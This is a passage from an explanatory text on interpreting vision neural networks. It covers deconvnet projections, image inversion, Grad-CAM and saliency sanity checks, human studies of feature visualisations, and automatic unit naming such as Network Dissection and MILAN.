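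This is one of the few cases in which pictures of units led directly to a better network, but the improvement doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. The smaller stride also gave the first layer 55×55 positions after pooling instead of 27×27, and the new network had denser connections in layers 3 to 5. Either change might have helped for other reasons. The first-layer filters can also be viewed without a deconvnet, because their weights apply to pixels.

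Zeiler and Fergus checked their projections by sliding a grey square over three photographs. The activity of the strongest layer-5 unit dropped sharply when the square covered the part the deconvnet had highlighted. This check is better evidence than the projections because it doesn't rely on any backward rule, though three photographs is a very small sample. It also showed that the strongest unit needn't determine the label. In one photograph, that unit responded to text on a car, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

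### Rebuilding the image from a whole layer

Inversion starts from all the activations in a layer and asks what image could have produced them. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, started from noise and used gradient descent to minimise

|Φ(x) − Φ₀|² / |Φ₀|² + λR(x),

where Φ(x) is the list of the layer's activations for image x, Φ₀ is the list to match, and R(x) penalises extreme pixel values and sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. Unlike the deconvnet, the search uses no switches or other information from the layers in between.

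Inverting each convolutional layer of a close copy of AlexNet produced a recognisable photograph, though a fuzzier one for deeper layers. Inverting the fully connected layers produced parts similar to those in the original, but arranged differently. For a photograph of a flamingo, the last two layers produced several flamingos, or pieces of them, in different places and sizes. These layers seem to record which parts are present but to be much less sensitive to their number and position.

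The reconstructions closely matched the target activations. For the last layer, the average mismatch was 8.5% of the typical distance between the activations of two different photographs. Making the smoothness penalty a hundred times weaker reduced the mismatch to 5.3%, but the pictures barely resembled natural images. Many unnatural images therefore produce almost the same activations in the network as the original photograph.

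Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to turn activations back into images. They gave it the activations for ImageNet photographs and minimised the squared difference between its output and the original pixels. The best output by this measure is the average of all the natural images that could have produced the activations.

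The 2×2 edge detector from the earlier examples gives 8 for a patch with 0 4 in both rows and also for a brighter patch with 2 6 in both rows, because it measures only the difference between left and right. If 90% of the training patches with an activation of 8 are the darker patch and 10% are the brighter one, a perfectly trained inverter will output their weighted average, 0.2 4.2 in both rows. That patch may never occur in a photograph, and its brightness comes from the inverter's training, since the activation contains no information about brightness.

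Dosovitskiy and Brox saw this happen with older, hand-designed image features. They computed the features from greyscale images, yet the inverters produced colour pictures, often with the right colours for sky, sea, grass and trees. The inverters sometimes left people grey and occasionally produced a wrong colour.

Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted the 1,000 class scores of their AlexNet-type network and got blurry pictures with the right colours and rough positions. The colours are unlikely to be guesses, because when they changed a red apple in a photograph to green and to blue, the reconstructions from the class scores had the new colours. Most of this information was in the 995 lowest scores, and the reconstruction depended little on the five highest.

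This seems to contradict Mahendran and Vedaldi, whose reconstructions from the higher layers lost colour and position. A likely explanation is that colour changes the activations only slightly. A search that stops at a close match can miss this change, while a trained inverter can learn to use it. Whatever the explanation, finding colour in a layer doesn't show how much the layers above rely on it.

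Dosovitskiy and Brox also replaced all the non-zero activations of the first fully connected layer with the same constant. The reconstructions hardly changed, so they depend on which units are active and hardly on how active they are. Their follow-up, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), reduced the blur that comes from averaging by adding a loss that rewards images another network classifies as real. Nguyen and colleagues used a generator trained with this kind of loss to picture units. The reconstructions are sharper, but invented detail is harder to spot.

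*Readout Representation* (2025) disturbed the activations of VGG-19, then reconstructed images from them using an untrained network as the image prior. Reconstructions from the early and middle layers stayed faithful even when the disturbance was large. Many different sets of activations can therefore represent the same image, and a good reconstruction doesn't mean that the exact activations matter.

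### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a common way to map an output to regions of an image. It stops at the last convolutional layer instead of going back to the pixels. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the calculation. For each unit k, we average the gradient of the class score over all positions of its feature map A_k. This average is the unit's weight α_k, and the map is

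ReLU(Σ α_k A_k).

Suppose one 2×2 feature map has an 8 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, with a weight of 0.5, and another has a 4 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere, with a weight of −1. The weighted sum has a 4 in the top left and a −4 in the bottom right, and the rectifier sets the −4 to zero. The map is coarse. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer has 14×14 positions, each standing for a 16×16 block of pixels. Guided Grad-CAM adds pixel-level detail by multiplying the map by the output of guided backpropagation.

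### Maps from networks with random weights

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They took Inception v3, a successor of GoogLeNet, and replaced its trained weights with random ones in 17 steps, working from the output back to the first layer. After each step they compared the new map with the original. They did the same with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

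The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, while those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same to the end. The result for Grad-CAM is less clear-cut, though, because on one similarity measure, which compares the structure of two images, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those from guided backpropagation.

Other methods, including one that multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, gave mixed results. A bird was still visible in that method's maps after many layers had been reset to random weights, although the signs of the values were scrambled. If three pixels have the values 0, 4 and 4, and their gradients are 3, −1 and 2, the products are 0, −4 and 8. With random gradients of −5, 2 and −3, they are 0, 8 and −12. The signs change, but a black pixel's product is always zero, so a digit on a black background remains visible whatever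 the weights are. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that only two of the methods fully passed, and notes that the measures sometimes distinguished maps that looked alike.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a digit as evidence for the class, which a person could easily have mistaken for a sensible explanation. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained network, gives pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps.

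### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that in a small network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, regardless of which class is being visualised.

A patch of two pixels shows why. Suppose the pixels are 0 and 4, and four filters have weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two respond positively, and their sum is (0, 2), which is the patch at lower contrast. Guided backpropagation adds up the filters that responded and drops all negative signals from above, so with many filters, everything except the patch cancels out. The gradient keeps the negative signals. It might subtract the second filter from the first, which gives (2, 0) and is unrelated to the patch.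 The deconvnet also returns noise in this small network, because it includes the filters that didn't respond. But if the network has max pooling, the switches mostly point to places where a filter responded, so the deconvnet reproduces the image too.

Trained networks redraw only part of the image because their filters let some patches through and block others. When Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 from the bottom up, each further group of convolutional layers removed more of the background. Training the fully connected layers made almost no difference. The maps therefore depend on training, but hardly on the class. In another experiment, a tiny change to a photograph of a panda made the network classify it as a busby. The gradient map changed a lot, while the other two maps stayed almost the same.

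These tests start from class scores, whereas Zeiler and Fergus started from single units. But Adebayo and colleagues cite later work by Mahendran and Vedaldi, which found that some of these methods also distinguish poorly between units. So a deconvnet picture of grass is weak evidence that a unit responds to grass. Covering the grass and checking whether the activation falls would be more convincing.

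### Replies and revisions

One reply is that the outcome depends on the test images. If a photograph contains a single object on a plain background, any method that picks up structure will highlight the object, whether or not the network has been trained. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a revised test that combines several objects, or parts of them, in one image, so that a map can show which of them matters for the class. Guided backpropagation passes this version. The result is compatible with Nie and colleagues' account, since trained convolutional layers could filter out the irrelevant object, but it shows that "independent of the model" was too strong a description of the method.

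*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) tested maps by removing the pixels they marked as important and measuring how the output changed. Maps from a fully randomised ResNet-34 did slightly better than random noise, which suggests that the architecture alone contributes something to the maps. Maps made before and after randomisation are therefore likely to be somewhat similar.

Researchers still use the tests in 2026, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three layers of VGG-16 and, citing published shortcomings of randomising from the top down, treats the result as a complementary check. Experiments by Nie and colleagues suggest one such shortcoming, which is that a map can depend heavily on the convolutional layers and still fail a test that randomises only the last three layers.

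*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) repeats that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet fail the weight-randomisation test, and calls the two tests of Adebayo and colleagues necessary but not sufficient. A map of pure noise that changed whenever the weights did would pass both tests but would not help anyone find a fault in the network.

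## Do the pictures let people predict what a unit will do?

If a picture shows what a unit responds to, someone who has studied the picture should be able to guess how the unit will respond to a photograph they haven't seen. In 2020, eleven years after Erhan and colleagues proposed activation maximisation, researchers first tested this for units in the middle of a network. People guess much better with synthetic pictures than without them, but better still with ordinary dataset examples. A 2026 control experiment found that some of people's correct guesses required no understanding of the unit.

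### Choosing between two photographs

In the standard experiment, a participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit on one side of the screen and nine that activate it as little as possible on the other. Two new photographs appear between them, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and the participant picks the one they think activates the unit strongly. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time on average.

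In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test on GoogLeNet with ten people who already knew about CNNs. They drew 36 units at random from all nine Inception modules and added nine whose pictures looked easy to interpret. Every participant worked with synthetic pictures made by the method of Olah and colleagues, with dataset examples, which were included only as a baseline, and with no reference images. Participants were right 82% of the time with the synthetic pictures, 92% with the dataset examples, and close to chance with no reference images. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with dataset examples than with synthetic pictures.

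In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, accuracy was 91% with dataset examples and 72% with synthetic pictures. The 13 laypeople did about as well as the 10 experts. When participants saw a single strongly activating image instead of all eighteen, accuracy fell to 73% and 64%. In the first experiment, units with easy-looking pictures were at most slightly easier to predict than randomly chosen units, so the units that appear in publications may not be much more interpretable than the rest.

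Dataset examples have an advantage here because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the synthetic pictures are meant to explain how a network responds to photographs. That's fair, but a test that uses only photographs can't show whether synthetic pictures are better at revealing patterns that rarely occur in them. The synthetic pictures also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, so participants had to extrapolate. Stopping the search at a normal activation didn't solve this, because the resulting pictures hardly resembled anything.

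The test was also deliberately easy. Ranked by how strongly they activated the unit, one test photograph was between 91st and 110th out of 50,000, and the other was among the 20 lowest. A participant could get every answer right for the wheel unit without learning about the clock faces. Borowski and colleagues looked through the trials themselves and were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image".

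### Covering part of the photograph

Supporters of synthetic pictures often claim that these, unlike photographs, isolate what causes a unit to respond. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit of GoogLeNet and made two copies, each partly covered by a 90×90-pixel square of plain colour. They placed the square where it left the activation lowest in one copy and highest in the other. Participants saw nine reference images and chose the copy they thought activated the unit more. If the reference images show that a unit responds to lawn mowers and not to grass, people should choose the copy in which the mower is still visible.

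The study involved 323 crowd workers, and the main comparison used five groups of 50. The group without reference images was right 60% of the time, and the group with synthetic pictures 67%. The other three groups saw dataset examples, a mixture of synthetic pictures and dataset examples, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that mattered most to the unit, and they scored between 66% and 67%. Two simple rules that use no reference images were each right 63% of the time. One was to pick the copy in which the main object is less hidden, and the other was to pick the copy whose square covers the less varied area. The two lead authors also took the test and beat the crowd workers by only 1 to 6 percentage points.

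So the synthetic pictures gave people no measurable advantage in predicting the effect of an intervention. They may still contain causal information, because the blurred photographs show directly which part matters and didn't help any more than the other pictures. Something other than the quality of the pictures may therefore have limited the scores. The square's fixed size and shape might be one reason, since it can't always cover the relevant part precisely. People also tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation.

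### Nine networks, and a score without people

Larger networks have more units, so each unit might need to respond to fewer different patterns and be easier to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on nine networks. They ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a modern CNN with 89 million, and included vision transformers and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Most were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, but two were first trained on 400 million images.

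They asked people to choose between two photographs, and tested 84 units drawn at random from each network (a later paper counts 80). Thirty crowd workers judged each unit, and more than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers. With dataset examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the standard transformer scored lower. The networks' own accuracy in classifying ImageNet photographs ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate networks were not easier to interpret.

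Dataset examples also helped people more than synthetic pictures did in every network where the researchers compared the two. They made no synthetic pictures for the transformers because they saw no well-justified way to make them. With synthetic pictures, people did significantly better on the ResNet-50 that resists adversarial examples than on any other network except GoogLeNet. This fits the earlier explanation that the noise in these pictures is related to adversarial examples.

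When Zimmermann and colleagues chose test photographs with less extreme activations, accuracy dropped steeply. This drop probably matters more than the comparison between networks, because it means a score of 80% applies only to photographs at the ends of each unit's activation range.

Collecting 130,000 answers is slow and expensive. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) proposes an automated score that replaces people's judgements with a measure of how similar pairs of images look. The score correlates well with the human results. The Brendel Group's page of interactive plots, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reports that it also reproduces the 2023 ranking of the networks. The workshop paper of the same title adds that the researchers checked the score's predictions in a new experiment with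 people. The score makes it possible to test every unit in a network, but the value of its agreement with the human experiments depends on how good those experiments are.

### Finding the answer by elimination

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) argue that people can solve the standard task without knowing what the unit responds to. Suppose several of the weakly activating images show corn, and so does one of the two new photographs. The unit evidently doesn't respond to corn, so the other photograph is probably the right answer, whatever it shows. A few participants described this strategy to Borowski and colleagues in 2020.

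To measure its effect, Colin and colleagues repeated the task for two of the nine networks, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/32. They kept the weakly activating images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These middle images contain almost no information about what the unit responds to, so someone relying on them would score about 50%.

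| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 46 |
| Trials | 2,480 | 1,840 |
| Accuracy with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| 95% confidence interval | 58.1–62.0% | 51.3–55.9% |
| Published accuracy with real examples | 83% | 80% |
| Gain from real examples, in percentage points | 23 | 26 |

People beat 50% for both networks, and the confidence intervals don't overlap, so elimination helps more with ResNet-50. ResNet-50 was easier to interpret in the published results, but people's accuracy rises further above the network's own baseline for ViT-B/32, by 27 points to 23 in the paper's figures (the rounded accuracies give 26). Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores from this task can't be compared between networks.

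The unequal baselines support that conclusion well, but the reversed ranking is much less secure because it depends on how we correct for the baseline. Suppose people either know the answer or toss a coin. An accuracy of 60% then means that they knew the answer in 20% of trials and guessed correctly in half of the rest. Likewise, 83% means that they knew it in 66% of trials. Elimination would explain 20 of those 66 points, leaving 46 out of a possible 80, or 57.5%. For ViT-B/32, the same calculation gives 7.2% with uninformative examples and 60% with real ones, leaving 52.8 out of a possible 92.8, or 56.9%. On this calculation, the two networks are practically tied.

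The automated score probably has the same problem, since it may reproduce the distortion if it reproduces a ranking that elimination has distorted. Elimination can't explain most of the success with real examples, though, since 83% is far above 60%. The comparison between dataset examples and synthetic pictures is also fairly safe, because participants could use elimination with either. In the 2020 study, participants still did better with dataset examples when they saw no weakly activating images.

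### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tasks. They used components from sparse autoencoders instead of single units, because single units can respond to several unrelated things. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs from different broad categories, they selected the three components that contributed most to the prediction of a classifier attached to the network. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different components per network.

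For each component, participants saw a synthetic picture made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activate the component, and a heat map for each photograph. The maps came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records the effect. In the pointing task, participants clicked where they expected the component to be active in a new photograph. In the describing task, they wrote a short description of what the component represents and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

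To score a click, Colin and colleagues compared it with the heat map of the new photograph. If p is the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and m is the share with a value below the map's average, the score is

p / (2m) if p is less than m, and otherwise 1/2 + (p − m) / (2(1 − m)).

Suppose a component is active in a small area, so that 80% of the pixels are below average. A click on a pixel that is higher than 90% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.1/0.4 = 0.75, and a click on one that is higher than 40% scores 0.4/1.6 = 0.25.

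Random clicks would average 0.35 in this example, not the 0.5 that Colin and colleagues treat as chance because it is the score for an average pixel. Eighty percent of the clicks would score 0.25 on average, and the rest 0.75. The overall average falls as the heat map becomes more concentrated, so networks can still have different baselines. This biases the score against components that are active in small areas.

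People may also be able to do well in this task without understanding the pictures. A component that matters to the classifier will often be active on the main object, so they could just click there. The 2021 study found that a similar rule was right 63% of the time in the occlusion task. Colin and colleagues report no control in which people click without having seen any pictures of the component.

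CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, scored how well each description matched small crops from the nine photographs. Descriptions of unrelated components score about 0.19. A language model scored how similar different people's descriptions of the same component were.

After quality checks, 377 participants and about 13,400 answers remained. All six networks were transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from class labels. The other four are foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other systems build on. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. The click scores below are out of 100.

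| Network | Click score | Match with images | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, which is about the same size as the four foundation models, beat all of them on click score and on both measures of the descriptions. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest click score and the lowest agreement. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to understanding, at least when comparing networks.

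The size of ViT-B's lead is uncertain. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heat maps from a different method, its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. The choice of ImageNet may also have favoured the two networks trained on labels, because the components tested were those that mattered most for telling ImageNet classes apart, and these may be easier to recognise in a network that learned to predict classes. Colin and colleagues instead attribute the gap to how foundation models are trained, and suggest that these models may have developed features that work well but that people can't easily understand.

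### Correlations over six networks

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties that go with high interpretability. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the networks in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. Interpretability did not correlate significantly with performance on any of three vision tasks, and they conclude that it is largely independent of capability.

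Six networks are too few to establish a trade-off between capability and interpretability. In an exact test on six pairs without ties, a rank correlation must be at least 0.886, in either direction, to be significant at the usual 5% level. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60, and those with performance at labelling the regions of an image were between −0.54 and −0.77. Correlations of this size over many networks would indicate a trade-off, but these data can't distinguish one from no relationship.

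The strongest positive result was for locality, meaning that a component is active in only a small part of the image. For a heat map with n pixels, they measured it as

(√n − |x|₁/|x|₂) / (√n − 1),

where |x|₁ is the sum of the values and |x|₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, the map 8 0 0 0 gets 1, the map 2 2 2 2 gets 0, and the map 4 4 0 0 gets 0.59. Locality had a correlation of 0.91 with the click scores, 0.99 with the match between descriptions and images, and 0.82 with agreement.

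The first two would pass the exact test. However, the experiment uses the same kind of heat map to measure locality, show people where the component is active, and score their clicks. A concentrated map is a clearer hint, so the design may account for part of the correlation. The locality measure also gives 4 0 0 4 the same value as 4 4 0 0, so it doesn't distinguish one active region from several scattered ones. When Colin and colleagues used file compression to measure how tightly the active pixels were grouped, only the correlation with agreement was significant.

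Colin and colleagues also found correlations of about 0.85 between interpretability and how closely a network's measure of similarity matches people's judgements for broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. These correlations are significant by the paper's approximate test but would fall just short by the exact test. Those from a second dataset were weaker and not significant. The main text reports 27 correlations between interpretability and other properties, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that six networks give little statistical power, that properties such as locality and similarity to human judgements may vary together, and that nearly all their networks are the same size.

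### How much can a maximum reveal?

People can predict a unit's behaviour from a picture only if the picture contains information about that behaviour. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked how closely synthetic pictures are related to a network's behaviour on photographs. They made pictures for the class outputs of GoogLeNet, where we know in advance what each output should respond to. They then measured how similar the activations in each earlier layer were for two photographs of the same class, for two photographs of different classes, and for a photograph and a synthetic picture of the same class. They rescaled the results so that same-class photographs score 1 and different-class photographs score 0. For example, if the correlation in some layer is 0.5 for two cat photographs, 0.3 for photographs of a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.35 for a cat photograph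 and a synthetic cat, the synthetic picture scores (0.35 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.25.

Through the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity for synthetic pictures stayed close to 0, meaning that a synthetic cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as to one of a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these pictures don't explain how the network processes photographs.

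This conclusion seems too strong. They accept that a good picture might differ from photographs in its low-level features, but expect it to activate the same units in layers that respond to parts of objects. Yet a picture of a cat without the usual sofa should leave the sofa units inactive, which lowers its correlation with photographs over all the units in a layer. The 82% accuracy in the first human experiment also shows that synthetic pictures contain some usable information about responses to photographs. The comparison is still a reason not to assume that a recognisable picture of a cat activates the cat output through the same intermediate units as a photograph.

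Geirhos and colleagues also proved that a maximum reveals very little about a function unless we already know a lot about it. Suppose that a unit's activation always lies between 0 and 1, and that we know which images give the highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. If we guess the midpoint for every other image, we can't be wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no method of predicting from the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because another unit could have the same two extreme images and make our prediction wrong by at least half the range. We can't even be sure of telling whether an activation is closer to the highest or the lowest.

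Two units can have the same highest- and lowest-activating images but respond differently to other images. Suppose one unit's activation is 0.9 times the amount of lawn mower in the image plus 0.1 times the amount of grass, with both amounts between 0 and 1, and a second unit has the two weights swapped. Both units have their highest activation, 1, for a mower on grass and their lowest, 0, for an image with neither. But a mower on concrete gives the first unit an activation of 0.9 and the second 0.1.

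People still can't predict a unit's activation from the pictures if they know only that the network has learned from data, or that the activation never falls as the inputs rise. They can predict it if the unit is constant, or if it is linear and has a single input. If they know that the activation changes slowly enough from one image to another, they can at least tell whether it is closer to its highest or lowest value.

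These worst-case results concern what someone can guarantee for every unit and every possible image. Prediction may work much better for typical units and ordinary photographs. The results also assume that we know only the two extremes and that the search had no penalty. With the penalty on the sum of squares described earlier, the best image for the first unit would contain nine times as much mower as grass, and the best image for the second would have the reverse, so we could tell the units apart from their pictures. Diverse pictures and examples from the middle of the range add information, but they don't guarantee correct predictions for an arbitrary network.

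Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it to make its synthetic pictures misleading while hardly changing its behaviour on photographs. They recommend using such pictures, always alongside dataset examples, to form hypotheses about a network but not to confirm them.

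## How can a unit be given a name, and how is the name checked?

Someone still has to interpret a picture of a unit, and a network can have thousands of units. Several methods instead name units automatically, with names such as "wheel" or "water that isn't blue", by comparing a unit's activations on a set of images with labels or descriptions of those images. A name is also easier to test than a picture because it implies a definite prediction, for example that the unit responds to wheels and that it responds to nothing else. Many of the usual tests check only one of these two parts.

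### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) merged five existing datasets into one called Broden, in which nearly every pixel has labels. Most of its 1,197 concepts are objects, scenes and parts of objects, and the rest are textures, materials and colours. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Labels for scenes and textures apply to the whole image.

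Network Dissection names a unit as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the frozen network and record the unit's feature map.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image, interpolating between the original positions.
4. Mark the pixels that reach the threshold as active.
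5. For each concept, count the pixels that are both active and labelled with the concept, and the pixels that are at least one of the two. Add up both counts over the dataset and divide the first total by the second.

The intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a unit matches a label. It is the number of pixels where the unit is active and the label is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. Suppose that, over the whole dataset, a unit is active on 400 pixels, 500 pixels are labelled "wheel", and 150 pixels are in both groups. Then 400 + 500 − 150 = 750 pixels are in at least one group, and the IoU is 150/750 = 0.20. Wheels that fail to activate the unit lower the score, although they would never appear in a grid of the unit's top images.

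The unit is named after the concept with the highest score, and Bau and colleagues call it a detector if that score is above 0.04. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because IoU is low whenever the two areas differ greatly in size. If a unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels and a colour covers 10% of them, the score can't exceed 0.05, even if every active pixel has that colour. Other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

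To check the names, Bau and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on scenes and showed crowd workers 15 images per unit, with the most active regions highlighted. The workers decided whether a phrase described most of these regions. The test covered only units that people had already managed to describe. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the work, break these units down by type:

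| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units that people could describe | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Colours and textures | 55 | 98 | 108 | 91 | 35 |
| Objects, parts and scenes | 2 | 26 | 137 | 158 | 151 |
| Materials | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Approval of people's descriptions | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Approval of Network Dissection's names | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

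The shift from colours and textures to objects agrees with what Zeiler and Fergus saw in their projections. The names fit worst in the first layer, where Broden has few suitable labels. Even in conv4, people described one unit as "horizontal lines", while the closest match in Broden was "crosswalk". Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit gets a low score if Broden has no label for what it detects, however obvious its meaning is to a person.

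### Comparing networks by their named units

Bau and colleagues counted how many different concepts had a detector in each network's last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. In the longer version of the paper, DenseNet comes second, but VGG has the most concepts per unit. Part of ResNet's lead therefore probably comes from its width, since the last layer of ResNet-152 has 2,048 units and that of VGG-16 has 512. Widening a layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 to 768 units also produced detectors for many more concepts at almost the same accuracy, though going to 1,024 or 2,048 units added little.

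Networks trained on scenes had detectors for more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet. Bau and colleagues suggest this is because a scene consists of several objects. The vocabulary may also favour scene networks, because ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, and units for different breeds would probably all count as the single concept "dog".

The training task also affected which concepts appeared. Zhou, Bau and colleagues examined 12 networks trained without human labels, for example by reassembling cut-up images or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network that had learned to colour greyscale photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input had no colour.

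A higher concept count doesn't imply a more accurate network. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, raised an AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of concepts. Randomly rotating a layer's axes reduced the count by 80% without changing what the network could compute.

A unit's name can also become wrong if the network is trained further. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues trained an ImageNet network further on scenes, only 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept their concept. One unit that had detected white dogs began detecting waterfalls.

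### From single words to formulas

A single concept is often too narrow a name for a unit. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) combines concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Suppose the unit in the example is also active on 100 of the 200 pixels labelled "clock face", and no pixel has both labels. "Wheel OR clock face" then covers 700 pixels, 250 of them active, and the IoU rises from 0.20 to 250/850 = 0.29.

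There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas kept the ten best at each length and extended only those. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that this shortcut can miss the best formula and proposes a search guaranteed to find it.

Mu and Andreas applied their method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The average IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. For unit 106, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula, which reached 0.17, included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, so the unit seems to detect most kinds of sports ground.

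Allowing longer formulas can't lower the best score, so part of the increase may come from fitting chance patterns in the dataset. An average of 0.099 means that the formula and the unit overlap on about 10% of the pixels that either one marks.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. The formulas alone aren't enough to make this distinction. The images for "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" showed vertical rails, for which Broden has no label, though the formula looks like an arbitrary list.

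These formulas also describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) therefore divides the activations into several ranges and looks for formulas for each.

### Free text and open word lists

Formulas still require images with labelled pixels, as *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating names, points out. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes a phrase instead of choosing from a list. Its developers showed people the 15 images that activated a unit most strongly, with the active regions highlighted, and asked what the regions had in common. They collected three descriptions for each of about 20,000 units in seven networks and used them to train a captioning model. For a new unit, MILAN takes 50 candidate phrases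 from this model and picks the one with the highest value of

log p(d|E) − 0.2 log p(d),

where p(d|E) is the estimated probability that a person would use the phrase d for the regions E, and p(d) is the probability that they would use it for any unit. Suppose "objects" has p(d|E) = 0.10 and p(d) = 0.05, and "splashes of water" has 0.08 and 0.0001. The scores are −1.70 and −0.68, so the more specific phrase wins even though people would use it slightly less often for these regions.

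On networks left out of the training data, MILAN's phrases were closer to people's descriptions than Network Dissection's names were. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are, while Network Dissection scored between 0.21 and 0.25. MILAN also made some mistakes, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes and leaving cupcakes out of its description of a unit that responded to both dog faces and cupcakes.

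The developers describe this comparison as a sanity check, not as evidence that MILAN is reliable. That caution is justified because BERTScore compares MILAN's descriptions with those of people who saw only the top 15 images. If people misread those images, a description that repeats their mistake gets a high score.

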